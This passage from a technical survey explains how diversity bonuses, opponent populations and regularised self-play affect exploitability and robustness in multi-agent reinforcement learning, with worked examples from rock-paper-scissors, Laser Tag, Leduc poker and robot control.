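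Their largest set of tests used payoff tables from 28 existing games, including one of matches between 888 AlphaStar agents. The baselines were self-play, PSRO, rectified Nash response and Pipeline PSRO, which trains several best responses in parallel. The determinantal method did at least as well as the PSRO baselines on exploitability in every game and came close to 0 in almost all of them. On the AlphaStar table, it needed fewer than 50 of the 888 agents, while the other methods levelled off at higher exploitability.

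Choosing from a finished table is much easier than training a new StarCraft agent, because a computer can find the exact best response by checking every row. These tests also applied the diversity bonus lightly, with the algorithm choosing the most diverse strategy with a probability of 0.15 and the ordinary best response otherwise.

Perez Nieves and colleagues also used the non-transitive mixture game, which has infinitely many strategies. Each strategy is a point on a plane with seven humps arranged in a ring. A player does well by staying near the humps, but the humps beat one another in cycles, so a population has to cover all seven to avoid being exploited. PSRO and rectified Nash response got stuck, while the determinantal method covered the humps and brought exploitability almost to 0. The method's weight on diversity rose from nearly 0 to 0.7 over 50 rounds, although the convergence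 proof for the related version of fictitious play requires that weight to fade to 0.

### Different actions and different results

Effective diversity and the determinantal measure both compare agents by their results. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, call this response diversity and distinguish it from behavioural diversity, which compares what agents do. They put both into the new agent's objective, each with its own weight:

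game result + λ₁ × behavioural diversity + λ₂ × response diversity.

The bonus for behavioural diversity uses the occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of situation and action occurs in play. The bonus is the gap between the new agent's occupancy measure and that of the population's current mixture when both play the same opponents. In a game with a single move, such as rock-paper-scissors, this is the gap between their action probabilities.

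Nobody can compute the occupancy measure exactly in a large game, so Liu and colleagues estimate novelty indirectly. They create a neural network with random weights and train a second network to imitate its outputs, using only situations and actions from the current mixture's games. The imitation is poor in unfamiliar situations, and the new agent earns a bonus wherever the error is large.

For response diversity, they measure how far the new agent's results lie from the gamescape. If m is the new agent's row of results, the bonus is

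min over β of ‖Mᵀβ − m‖²,

where β ranges over all mixtures of the existing agents. Suppose both players' populations contain rock and paper. Rock's results against them are (0, −1) and paper's are (1, 0). Scissors' results are (−1, 1), and the nearest mixture is half rock and half paper, with results of (0.5, −0.5). The squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A copy of paper scores 0, as does any mixture of rock and paper. The dud's results are (−1, −1), at a squared distance of 1 from rock's, so it still earns a bonus for losing to everyone.

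Liu and colleagues warn from experience that response diversity can push a new agent towards even worse results if the agent starts from a bad position. They therefore first train for game results and behavioural diversity, then add response diversity. But behavioural diversity also rewards differences that don't affect the game.

They compared the methods on the mixture game. The bottom four methods in the table all add a bonus to Pipeline PSRO.

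| Method | Exploitability in the mixture game |
|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 |
| Rectified Nash response | 0.549 |
| Pipeline PSRO, no bonus | 0.132 |
| With determinantal measure | 0.132 |
| With response diversity | 0.138 |
| With behavioural diversity | 0.411 |
| With both | 0.133 |

All of the improvement here came from adding several agents in parallel. No diversity bonus lowered exploitability below that of Pipeline PSRO, and rewarding behavioural diversity alone tripled it. These results are much less favourable to diversity bonuses than those Perez Nieves and colleagues got on the same kind of game.

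Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is the wrong measure for a population. Suppose one player has rock, paper and scissors while the opposing population has only rock. In the Nash mixture between the two populations, the first player always chooses paper, which has an exploitability of 1, even though that player could use the equal mixture. They propose population effectivity instead, which is the result that a population's best mixture can guarantee against any opponent. In a symmetric game, this is population exploitability with the sign reversed.

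By that measure, the combined bonus narrowly came first. Against the strongest opponents in the test, it scored −0.122, compared with −0.123 for the determinantal measure and −0.125 for Pipeline PSRO without a bonus.

The combined bonus also produced the lowest exploitability on the AlphaStar table. In simulated eleven-a-side football, agents trained with it had the largest goal difference against the built-in opponents and won about 60% of matches against agents trained with the other methods. Liu and colleagues did not measure exploitability in football because they expected any trained best response to be too inaccurate. They tuned the two weights extensively for each experiment.

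A later attempt at unification focuses on the mathematical form. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) lists a unified diversity measure that Zongkai Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, and Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give its formula in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. One describes each agent by a list of numbers, builds a matrix K of the similarities between agents, and computes

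Div = f(e_1) + f(e_2) + … + f(e_n),

where e_1 to e_n are the eigenvalues of K, which show how far the agents spread out in each independent direction. Different choices of f give different measures. With L as the similarity matrix and f(e) = e/(1 + e), the result is the determinantal measure. Two identical agents have eigenvalues of 2 and 0 and score 2/3 + 0, as before.

The formula does not specify what the list of numbers should contain. According to Yao and colleagues, the 2022 work tested its new measure only with lists of game results, so it had the same limits as response diversity.

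### Why a more diverse population need not be safer

Yao and colleagues proved that a population with a larger gamescape can be more exploitable than one with a smaller gamescape. Since the earlier measures all aim to enlarge the gamescape, a population can score better on them without being closer to equilibrium.

Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors that gives three extra moves to the first player only. Each works like an ordinary move, except that it beats that move instead of drawing with it. Super-scissors, for example, beats scissors as well as paper. The first player's population contains scissors, super-rock and super-paper, and there are two candidates to add next.

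| First player's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Super-rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Super-paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate 1: super-scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate 2: half rock, half super-rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The opposing population so far contains only rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two. Super-scissors gets the same results against these opponents as ordinary scissors, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. Candidate 2 has a new pattern of results and enlarges the gamescape, so a method that rewards a larger gamescape would choose it.

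That choice is useless because super-rock does at least as well as candidate 2 against every move. With or without candidate 2, the best mixture of the population guarantees an average result of 0.2. With super-scissors, the first player can mix the three improved moves equally and guarantee 1/3, the best possible in this game. But the advantage of super-scissors appears only against scissors, which the opposing population lacks.

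The theorem establishes only that a larger gamescape doesn't guarantee lower exploitability, and that exploitability can fall without a larger gamescape. It doesn't establish how often either happens in practice. As the counterexample shows, both can happen because response diversity depends on the opponents that training has already found, while exploitability depends on every possible opponent.

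Yao and colleagues therefore compare policies directly. They call the set of all mixtures of a population's policies its policy hull, and reward a new policy for its distance from the nearest policy in that set:

maximise Σ p_i u(v, w_i) + λ × min over h in the hull of E[KL(v(s) ‖ h(s))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of action probabilities. AlphaStar used it to keep agents close to human play, but here it rewards agents for being different. E averages the gap over the situations s that come up when v plays the population's mixture. Finding the nearest mixture exactly would be slow, so the method samples mixtures from the hull and uses the closest one. In Leduc poker, this took 7.9% of the computing time.

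The measure avoids the mistake in the counterexample because super-scissors is a new policy, even though its results resemble those of existing policies. If one population's hull contains another's, its population exploitability is guaranteed to be no higher than the other's. If the method finds the exact optimum in each round, the hull is also guaranteed to keep growing until it contains an equilibrium of the full game.

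The guarantee is limited. The dud would earn a bonus because it lies outside the hull of rock and paper, but adding it would not reduce exploitability. Plain PSRO with exact best responses also reaches an equilibrium without the bonus, as double oracle does. The bonus might help PSRO reach one faster, but experiments have to show whether it does.

They varied λ in two games, using three runs per setting in Leduc poker and five in the mixture game.

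| Leduc poker: λ | Exploitability | Mixture game: λ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.409 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 | 1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 | 2 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 5 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 10 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 50 | 0.082 |

The best setting reduced exploitability by 40% in Leduc poker and by 96% in the mixture game. In poker, the largest λ left agents more exploitable than no bonus (λ = 0), but in the mixture game even λ = 50 was far better than no bonus. These figures are not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues', because Yao and colleagues average exploitability over the two players while Liu and colleagues sum it, and the two groups weight the transitive part of the game differently.

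Yao and colleagues offer no rule for choosing λ. In a small game, one can pick the best value by measuring exploitability, but that measurement is not available in a large game.

On the AlphaStar table, the new method reached lower exploitability than PSRO, Pipeline PSRO, rectified Nash response, the determinantal method and Liu and colleagues' combined bonus. In Leduc poker, it was compared with only the first three, because the determinantal method does not scale to reinforcement learning, according to Liu and colleagues, and the code for the combined bonus in complex games was unavailable. The same three were the baselines in Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, where exact exploitability could be computed with five prize cards and the new method again did best.

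With eight cards, the only practical way to compare the methods was in head-to-head matches. The new method won 58% of games against PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash response. Rectified Nash response lost to every other method, including the plain PSRO it was meant to improve.

### Archives of different good solutions

All these methods need a λ because they add difference and game results into a single score. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping an archive. In MAP-Elites, the best-known version, a researcher chooses a few features of behaviour and uses them to divide the possible behaviours into cells. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a random solution from the archive, changes it slightly, tests it, and finds the cell for its behaviour. The new solution enters the archive if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the one already there.

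Solutions are grouped into cells by features of their behavior, and each competes only with others in its cell. A weak but unusual solution can therefore survive, and a later change may make it strong. A good solution gets no extra reward for becoming more unusual, but any solution that falls in an empty cell is kept. The result depends on which features the researcher chose.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used such an archive in *Digital Red Queen*, a study of Core War, a programming game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A large language model writes the programs and suggests changes to them. The archive sorts them by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover. The best program in each round becomes a champion, and the next round's programs fight all the earlier champions at once.

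Programs from single rounds were specialists. Together they beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but each beat only about 28% of them. As Kumar and colleagues ran more rounds, the champions did better against human-written programs not used in training, and champions from separate runs behaved more alike.

Diversity within the search and among the opponents thus made the final programs less diverse. That is not a problem if the goal is one robust program, and a bonus for differing from other champions might have worked against that goal. But none of the human-written programs was built to beat a particular champion.

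Archives are harder to use when both sides of a game are evolving, because a solution's performance and behaviour depend on its opponent. A cat may score well against one slow mouse but fail against every other mouse. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. Their algorithm fixes a set of opponents from one side, builds an archive for the other side against each opponent, picks new opponents from those archives, and switches sides.

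The original algorithm picked opponents that behaved differently from one another. Anne and colleagues instead hold a tournament between the archived solutions and the previous opponents. For each solution, they rank the opponents by how well it did against them. They group solutions with similar rankings and pick the best from each group. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this replaces behavioural diversity with response diversity, but it requires extra games.

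The researchers tested the methods on Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. The table gives typical results for the cats. A score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse.

| Result for the cats | Opponents chosen by ranking | By behaviour | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest win rate of any cat | 56.7% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Highest worst-case score of any cat | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
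| Worst score if the best-suited cat meets each mouse | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Choosing opponents by behaviour was little better than choosing them at random, and it gave the pursuers in the other chase a lower win rate. Choosing by ranking clearly improved the cats as a group. For every mouse in the final tournament, the set contained a cat that caught it comfortably, but even the most robust cat failed to catch at least one mouse. In Pong, none of the selection methods improved the worst-case result, and in a typical run even the most robust agent lost every point to at least one opponent.

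## Why varied opponents stay useful after training has converged

An older use of variety in reinforcement learning is exploration. An agent choosing between two slot machines has to try both to learn which pays better, so designers often add a bonus for trying unfamiliar things. Once the agent knows which machine is better, each further pull on the worse one loses money, so the bonus can fall to zero. Some bonuses shrink on their own. For example, if the agent earns extra reward wherever a second network predicts badly, that reward shrinks as the network learns.

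A robust policy mixes its moves in particular proportions because some opponent would exploit any other mix. If that opponent disappears from training, the agent can score higher by abandoning the policy, however well it has learned it.

### Losing an equilibrium by training on

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent has converged on playing each move equally often, which has an exploitability of 0. Its developers then drop scissors from the opponent pool, and the agent keeps training against rock and paper in equal shares. Paper averages 1/2 against this pool, scissors 0 and rock −1/2. A simple learning rule multiplies each move's probability by e^(average payoff), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

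| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average result in training | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2% | 87% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The agent ends up playing pure paper, with an exploitability of 1. If it plays paper with probability p and rock with probability r, it averages (p − r)/2 in training. A scissors player would win p − r from it, so its exploitability is twice its training score. A chart of that score would show steady improvement while the agent became more exploitable.

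If scissors returns as a fixed third of the pool, every move averages 0. This stops training from pushing the agent away from the equal mixture, but it doesn't correct accidental changes. To correct them, the pool has to respond to the agent. Suppose the agent has drifted to 40% paper and 30% each of rock and scissors. It now averages 0.1 against rock, 0 against paper and −0.1 against scissors. AlphaStar's rule for favouring hard opponents weights each one by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against it, with a draw counted as half a win. This would give the scissors player 40% of the games and the rock player 27%. Paper then averages −0.13 and the other two moves about 0.07 and 0.06, so the agent moves away from paper again.

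### What convergence leaves open

An agent converges only with respect to the opponents it meets. Czempin and Gleave (2022) point out in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that more self-play after convergence is usually useless. The choice of opponents therefore matters more than the length of training. Ding trained exploiters against several finished agents and found that an agent trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained with two-player methods.

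In the example above, the agent gave up its balance because doing so improved its results. A neural network can also forget a skill without gaining anything, because it uses the same weights in many situations, and an update that helps against current opponents can worsen its play against absent ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this forgetting as a well-known weakness of self-play and recommends AlphaStar's remedy of prioritised games against past opponents. AlphaStar's developers also saw forgetting when an agent trained by plain self-play lost more than half its games to some past version of itself.

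In a cyclic game, the solution is a mixture of strategies, so no opponent becomes obsolete. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary creates a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that picks a new random direction at every step is no better, because its gusts cancel out on average. The robot needs to expect a strong, steady wind from either side, which two adversaries, one for each side, can provide but the usual kind of single adversary can't.

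Finally, the opponents in training are only approximate best responses, and each may miss a weakness that another would find. Suppose a fresh attacker has a 10% chance of finding a particular exploit. Ten attackers would all miss it 35% of the time, and forty would all miss it 1.5% of the time. These figures assume that the attackers search independently, which is optimistic, since the KataGo attackers repeatedly found the same ring exploit.

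### The bonus fades and the opponents stay

None of this justifies continuing to reward an agent for being different. Perez Nieves and colleagues proved that fictitious play with a diversity bonus converges, but their proof requires the bonus weight λ to decay to 0.

It is easy to see why. Let b be the true best response and v the response that the bonus selects. Since v has the highest total of game result and bonus,

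result(v) + λ Div(v) ≥ result(b) + λ Div(b),

and therefore

result(b) − result(v) ≤ λ [Div(v) − Div(b)].

The diversity bonus can reduce the agent's payoff by up to λ times the difference in diversity. The theorem behind the proof allows for imperfect responses only if their errors shrink to 0, which a constant λ doesn't ensure. Fictitious play, however, keeps every past strategy in the average opponent that each new response plays against.

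Smooth fictitious play, an older method, has the same condition. Its bonus rewards entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. Take rock-paper-scissors with the dud, the fourth move that loses to the other three, and give both players an entropy bonus with weight λ. When play settles, each move's probability is proportional to e^(payoff/λ). Let rock, paper and scissors each have probability q and the dud d. The three good moves then average d, since their results against one another cancel out, and the dud averages −3q. The gap is d + 3q, which is 1 because the probabilities add up to 1. Each good move is therefore e^(1/λ) times as likely as the dud, so

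d = 1 / (1 + 3e^(1/λ)).

An opponent who always plays rock wins d per game, so d is also the exploitability. It is 0.11 for λ = 1, 0.04 for λ = 0.5 and 0.002 for λ = 0.2, and it approaches zero only as λ does. Adding opponents does not leave this remaining exploitability, because the agent's reward is still the result of the game.

### Up to eighty opponents in Laser Tag

Few experiments have tested a population against newly trained attackers, the test that matters for exploitability. Czempin and Gleave ran this test with one agent, the protagonist, and n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so the method took n + 1 times as much computation as training the protagonist alone.

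The experiment used a zero-sum version of the laser tag game in which Lanctot and colleagues had measured overfitting to partners. In each setting, five protagonists trained for 25 million steps, and then three attackers trained against each one for up to 50 million. Against agents from plain self-play, the average attacker pulled ahead in fewer than 15 million steps.

Attackers needed more training to beat agents trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents than to beat self-play agents. The results were noisy, but larger populations generally increased the training needed, to almost twice the self-play amount for the largest population. Each increase in population size helped less than the last.

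Attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the average attacker got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end of training at 50 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play agent is less stable. The self-play agents also varied widely in robustness, with some hard to attack, while attacks on the population-trained agents gave more uniform results.

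The second game, Simple Push, has an aggressor and a defender who move around two landmarks. The aggressor does best when it is near the target landmark and the defender is far away, but only the defender knows which landmark is the target. The aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements, so the defender can mislead it. Attacks worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each player send the other one of 50 signals, which had no effect on the game and which a good player would ignore. An attacking defender then scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as a normal defender did.

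Training against two opponents was enough to stop this. An attacker given the same amount of training as its victim did no better than the victim's ordinary opponents had, and one given twice as much gained only a modest advantage. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 brought no further improvement. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a handful of broad strategies. If so, the population size an agent needs would depend on how many strategies a game has, which may have little to do with how many positions it has, but two games are too few to confirm this.

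In Laser Tag, a population of 80 uses about 2 billion training steps but forces the attacker to train for at most about 15 million more. Czempin and Gleave argue that the defence can still be worthwhile because a defender can sometimes limit how many games an attacker gets to practise, and a developer with computing power left over after convergence has few other uses for it. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if training pushed them to be as different as possible, but they did not test this.

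### Adversaries that push a robot around

Vinitsky and colleagues trained simulated walking robots against a population of adversaries that stood in for an unpredictable environment. In each training episode, one adversary, drawn at random, added to each of the robot's actions by up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum. As in Laser Tag, the adversaries differed only in their random starts.

The researchers then swapped adversaries between training runs. A robot that had trained against one adversary did well against that one and very badly against those from other runs, although its training score did not reveal the problem. Robots that had trained against three did about equally well against every adversary. This may have been because the adversaries in a population of three were weaker, so Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the robots under unfamiliar friction, with no adversary present.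 The table gives the average reward.

| Robot | No adversary in training | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population made a large difference for the one-legged Hopper, a moderate one for Half-Cheetah and hardly any for Ant. In further tests with up to eleven adversaries, Hopper did best with about three. The total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this is why larger populations did worse. Czempin and Gleave later gave every opponent full training to avoid the problem.

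Vinitsky and colleagues admit that they have no compelling theory of why the population helped. It may have approximated the mixture that the robot needs to face, as in the example of the side winds, or it may only have made it more likely that at least one adversary was strong. They suggest testing this by giving a single adversary a source of randomness, so that it can represent a mixture by itself. If the population's advantage then disappeared, the mixture explanation would look right.

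### When old opponents get in the way

Keeping every past opponent is not always best on a limited budget. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a controller for two wind turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind can steer its wake away from the rear one and raise the total power. An adversary falsified the sensor readings, within limits, to make the controller turn the turbines the wrong way.

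The study compared three training schemes. In the first, called the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. The second drew with equal probability from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. The third trained one controller and one adversary at the same time.

The arms race led to visible forgetting. The controller from round 6 could no longer handle ordinary noise, and the one from round 9 did badly even with accurate sensors. The scheme that kept old adversaries did best under both of these normal conditions in nearly every round. But when Quick and colleagues tested the best controller from each scheme against the strongest adversaries from all three, the arms-race controller did much better than the others. In its worst case it still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind, while the other two lost 32% and 39% in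 theirs. The controller that lost 39% had been trained only on ordinary noise.

Picking the best controller from a series hides much of the forgetting. The winner came from round 7, so the lapses in rounds 6 and 9 didn't count against it. Quick and colleagues also stress that results varied a great deal with the random seed and that other seeds would almost certainly give different results. They did not train a new adversary against the chosen controllers. Still, discarding opponents could plausibly help, because each round lasted 250,000 steps and a controller that faced eight old adversaries had only about 30,000 steps for each.

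*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in the card game Big 2, an agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted player, while one trained against its own earlier versions won 40.6%. The study attributes the difference to old versions diluting the learning signal when the training budget is small, and suggests that their variety might help in longer training. By contrast, Ananda Kumar's Exploding Kittens agents did better against outside opponents if they had kept playing against fixed opponents.

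### Spinning tops

A more fundamental objection is that cycles may matter less as players get better. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the strategies of a game to a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is widest among mediocre strategies and narrows towards the best ones, where the more skilful player usually wins regardless of style.

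"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have an enormous number of strategies at intermediate skill levels that beat one another in cycles. In a long game, players can use their opening moves as a code for the strategy they are following, while both sides can still win or lose. Each strategy then reads its opponent's code, looks up the pair in a table, and deliberately wins or loses as the table specifies. Such strategies can produce any pattern of results, including one huge cycle. In Go, the code can carry at least 1,000 bits, which allows a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody plays like this, but the proof shows that no population could cover all the ways to lose.

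For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents, mostly search programs of varying strength, and sorted them into layers. The first layer consists of the agents in the Nash mixture of the whole set. Removing those agents and solving the game again gives the second layer, and so on. In games that people play for fun, the middle layers were the largest, but Colonel Blotto and the disc game did not have this shape. *JiangJun* (2023) found the wide middle in more than 10,000 recorded games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among players of middling skill.

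Czarnecki and colleagues see this as an argument for training against populations, at least while agents are still improving. If a population contains a whole layer, an agent that beats all of its members must belong to a higher layer. They simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest agent in a population with the weakest available one that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost every game. The layers shrink towards the top, so a strong agent should need fewer opponents than a mediocre one. An agent that starts from human play or uses search may skip the largest layers.

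On this view, developers could safely drop many old opponents late in training, though perhaps not all. Even in 3×3 Go, the strongest layers contained several strategies that an agent would have to mix.

The cycle between KataGo, its attacker and human amateurs fits the theory poorly but doesn't strictly contradict it. A higher layer does at least as well as a lower one when each plays its best mixture, but a single agent from the higher layer can still lose to a particular agent from a much lower one. The sampled agents also came from ordinary search, and none had trained to beat another, so the sample would probably miss the strange opponents that make a strong agent exploitable.

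### Self-play without a population

Another line of research removes cycling by changing the learning rule. When the earlier agent, which plays 40% paper and 30% each of rock and scissors, plays against itself, scissors scores 0.1 on average, paper 0 and rock −0.1, so the agent shifts towards scissors. This takes its strategy around the equal mixture instead of back to it. An entropy bonus favours whichever moves have become rare, which pulls the strategy towards the equal mixture, so it spirals inwards instead of circling. Near the equal mixture, the agent plays all three moves often, so it is a varied opponent for itself.

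DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 agent for Stratego, relied on a method of this kind. Stratego is a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) later reached vastly superhuman play for a few thousand dollars, using regularised self-play and search.

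Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge to populations in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They suspected that self-play had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned it poorly, in particular by setting the entropy bonus too low. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games with millions of decision points, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They then tested seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 settings and ran the best five again with new seeds.

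Three ordinary self-play methods with an entropy bonus did best and were about equal. Heinrich and Silver's two-network version of fictitious self-play and the algorithm behind DeepNash usually did worse than those three methods. PSRO did poorly in three of the games. It found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but only with certain settings and seeds.

Rudolph and colleagues qualify their findings. Four of the five games resemble one another, and they tested only the original PSRO out of dozens of variants. Every run stopped at 10 million steps, when all the algorithms still seemed to be improving. That limit especially disadvantages PSRO, which has to divide its steps among many separate best responses. Even so, the results are evidence against the common assumption that self-play needs a population to avoid cycling.

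Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, took the same approach to a real-time strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. Their agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, always against its current self, with an entropy bonus that shrank over time. It came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public server. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

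Straka and colleagues retained information from earlier in training in the agent's weights rather than in its opponents. They deployed a running average of the network over roughly its last 1,000 updates, which they expected to retain skills against styles of play that the newest network no longer met. The average beat the newest network for most of training, by 65 Elo points on average and by 32 at the end. Averaging also smooths abrupt changes from single updates, so the gain may have little to do with retaining old skills.

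The 256 games against one expert test repeated play better than AlphaStar's anonymous matches did. But Straka and colleagues did not train an attacker against their agent, and KataGo had also looked superhuman until someone trained one against it. An entropy bonus deals with cycling, which may not have been KataGo's main problem. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise. If the problem was that self-play produced too few rings, as KataGo's developer thinks, a learning rule that prevents cycling would not necessarily have helped.

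Variety also showed no clear benefit in a cooperative setting. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, studied simulated teams in which observers spot targets for drones to catch. They trained some agents with teammates that rotated among three learning algorithms, and others with teammates that all used the same algorithm. When paired with a teammate trained with a fourth algorithm, the agents from the rotation averaged a reward of 174.5 and the others averaged 129.4. The difference was not statistically significant because rewards varied so much from game to game, with standard deviations of 180 and 154. The rotation also took three times as much training in total.

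LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates who are still learning provide some variety because their behaviour keeps changing. This variety disappears once everyone has converged. Their result is also weak evidence about exploitability, since an unfamiliar teammate may be awkward to work with but has no incentive to look for an agent's weaknesses.

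## How a reward for difference pulls an agent off its task

A diversity bonus can cost an agent performance even when training works perfectly. Let J be an agent's score on its task, such as its win rate, and D its difference from other agents. Let π* be the policy with the highest J and π_λ the policy with the highest J + λD. The bound that explained why λ has to fade in fictitious play holds for any such task:

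J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≤ λ[D(π_λ) − D(π*)].

The left side is the drift.

Suppose strategy A wins 62% of games and has a difference score of 0.1, while strategy B wins 55% and has a difference score of 0.9. If the difference bonus has weight λ, the total reward is 0.62 + 0.1λ for A and 0.55 + 0.9λ for B. The two are equal at λ = 0.07/0.8 = 0.0875. The agent keeps playing A until λ passes that value, then switches to B, and its win rate drops at once from 62% to 55%.

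The same bonus can make a population weaker one agent at a time. Once another agent plays B, B no longer counts as different, and the next agent has to find another strategy to earn the bonus. If λ is 0.2, A scores 0.64, so a new strategy with a difference of 0.9 scores higher than A if it wins more than 46% of games.

The bound gives only limited protection. A learner that ends up ε short of the best possible total can lose up to ε more on the task than the bound allows. Some measures of difference also have no upper limit, so even a small λ can let the difference reward outweigh the whole game result. For example, if an agent always plays a move that the nearest other policy plays once in a thousand times, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 6.9. If the other policy plays it once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8. Finally, J is the score with the opponents or partners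 the agent trains with, so the bound does not limit how badly the agent does with anyone else.

### Strange play that still wins

An agent can play unusually without drifting from its task. Diego Schwimer, a professional StarCraft II player who competes as Kelazhur, described AlphaStar's gameplay as "unimaginably unusual", with strategies and a style entirely its own. He credited the league, and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Grzegorz Komincz also said the agent had developed strategies different from human players'. Dario Wünsch, another professional, was struck more by how well AlphaStar judged when to fight and when to retreat, and said that it felt like playing a real game of StarCraft. DeepMind published these remarks in its announcement, and all three players had advised the project, so they are hardly independent reviews.

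Still, AlphaStar won most of its games against people without a bonus for differing from other agents. Its training even penalised it for departing from human play, so its odd strategies had to win, at least against the league, to persist.

An agent can drift from its task and still win most of its games. In the example above, strategy B wins 55% of the time, and a spectator would see an original player with a good record. The loss shows only if we compare B with A, which the agent would have played without the bonus.

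### The added reward that does no harm

Some added rewards never change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified them in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. Over a whole game that starts in s₀, the added rewards come to

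[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

provided the potential is 0 when the game ends. Everything in between cancels. Two policies that start from the same situation get the same total, so whichever was better before is still better.

Ng, Harada and Russell mention a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving towards its goal but received no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Potential-based shaping would have penalized the bicycle for the part of each circle that led away from the goal. They also proved that any added reward on moves that does not have this form makes the wrong policy optimal in at least one task.

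A diversity bonus generally lacks this guarantee because its total depends on how the agent plays. In the example, the total is 0.1λ for A and 0.9λ for B. If the total were the same for every policy, it would give the agent no reason to play differently from the others. A designer could base a potential on other agents' behaviour, for instance by making Φ high in situations they rarely reach, but the agent would lose the added reward when it left those situations or the game ended. This might help the agent explore, but it would not make a weaker strategy optimal just because it was different.

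The other agents also keep changing. A bonus that depends on them can change which policy is optimal whenever the population gains a member, even if the rules of the game and the opponent's play stay the same.

### Best responses that stop maximising reward

In PSRO, each new agent is supposed to be a best response to the population's mixture. Huang, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflux-PSRO* that diversity bonuses pull these responses away from maximising reward. The population then fills with weak policies, and exploitability stays high until training has covered nearly every strategy.

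In one example, a monster chases a human on a seven-by-four grid. The human moves one square at a time towards a shelter, while the monster can move up to two squares in a straight line. The human survives by changing direction often. Two policies in the population do this fairly well, but each eventually runs straight for too long and gets caught. Adding a third, weaker policy because it is different does not help, but starting with one of the good policies and switching to the other at the right square wins the game.

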